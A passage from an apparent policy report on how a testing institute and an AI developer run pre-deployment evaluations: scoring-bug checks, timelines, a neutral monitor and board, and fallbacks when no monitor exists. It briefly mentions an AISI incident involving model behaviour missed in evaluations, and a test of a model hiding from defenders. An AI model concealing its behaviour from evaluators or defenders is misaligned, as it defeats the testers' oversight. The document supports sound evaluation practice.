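| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so a rule that moved testers up one level at a time could have replaced a test with an easier one. The institute should order its list by how older models scored rather than by the difficulty labels.

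The search for scoring faults can also be one-sided. The International Network advises testers to read transcripts of failed runs in particular. This is a good way to find bugs, but it mostly finds those that made the model look weaker than it is. The plan should require the institute to read as many successful runs, chosen at random, as failed ones.

A developer facing bad results could also abuse its freedom to stop a test by claiming a danger and using up several days, so the deadline extension for suspended access should also cover a stop by the developer. A prompt written record is also useful for legal reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories have only two days to report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure.

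The board meets in the week after the findings are due and reads the whole log. In the example, it might require the next plan to list the version of every program on the test networks, and it might add the test of hiding from defenders to the basic plan. After its July incident, AISI began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. The board could ask for a similar audit whenever it finds a new type of fault in a log.

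The parties could keep the log until ten years after the model goes on the market, which is how long signatories of the EU Code keep old versions of their model documentation.

### Windows of five or sixty days

How much to rely on rules, the monitor or the board depends on how much of the testing window is spent waiting for a decision. A request that stops all testing waits an average of two and a half days for a weekly board, however long the test lasts, so a short test loses a larger share of its time.

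| Window | Average wait for a weekly board | Disputed or unforeseen requests | New checkpoint | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 50% of the window | Two named engineers, same day | Findings cover only the tested version | Wait for the next plan |
| 20 days | 12.5% | Monitor, within 4 or 8 hours | One, with minimum repeats | Up to two days |
| 60 days | 4% | Board; the monitor if testing stops | On two dates fixed in advance | Up to six days |

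Five days can be enough for a good test if the institute has already built it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, and reported results from 12 runs on Zero Energy. But a five-day test leaves hardly any time for changes. The monitor's four hours are 2.5 percent of a 20-day window. The same share of five days is one hour, which is too short for an outsider to understand an unfamiliar harness. The plan should allow only safety stops, listed replacements and corrections that an engineer from each side confirms the same day. The institute notes every other request in the report. If the developer changes the model on day 3, the institute finishes testing the old version and says so prominently.

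With a Monday board, the same six requests would still use up five days, but that is only 8 percent of a 60-day window, compared with 25 percent of a 20-day one. The board could then decide on extra tests, disputed replacements and which results remain valid after a new checkpoint, drawing on more expertise than one monitor has. The monitor would step in only when a request stopped all testing or the board deadlocked.

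Sixty working days is twelve weeks, longer than the usual gap between flagship models, so the developer would probably want to update the model more than once. Delivering new versions on fixed dates, such as days 20 and 40, would let the institute plan its repeat tests. Twelve weeks is still too short to build another range as hard as Zero Energy, so the institute would still need replacements ready beforehand.

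### If no monitor is available

Two named people, one from each side, can take the monitor's place if neither has seen the results. They work to the same time limits. If they disagree, the default outcomes in the table apply, except for new checkpoints, where the institute chooses which extra tests to repeat, as long as they fit within the reserve days.

In the example, this changes little for the scoring bug, the easy test and the extra test. The hardened network also stays in the plan, because the default is to refuse to drop a test. But nobody neutral decides whether the outdated program made the network too weak, so the report has to print both engineers' opinions. If there is time, the institute could update the program and repeat a few attempts. Readers would learn more from that than from either opinion.

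Restarting after the safety stop is harder. If the two people disagree, testing stays stopped, so the side that wants less testing can get its way by refusing to agree. To prevent this, the parties could name in advance an outside security engineer whose only task would be to confirm that the gap is closed. Such an engineer should be easier to find than a monitor who understands the whole test.

Without a monitor, nobody could stop the two sides from agreeing to drop an awkward test, so they would still need an outsider to check the draft report against the plan and the log. In the example, that check would take about one of the three analysis days, and the two sides should reserve that day in the plan from the start.
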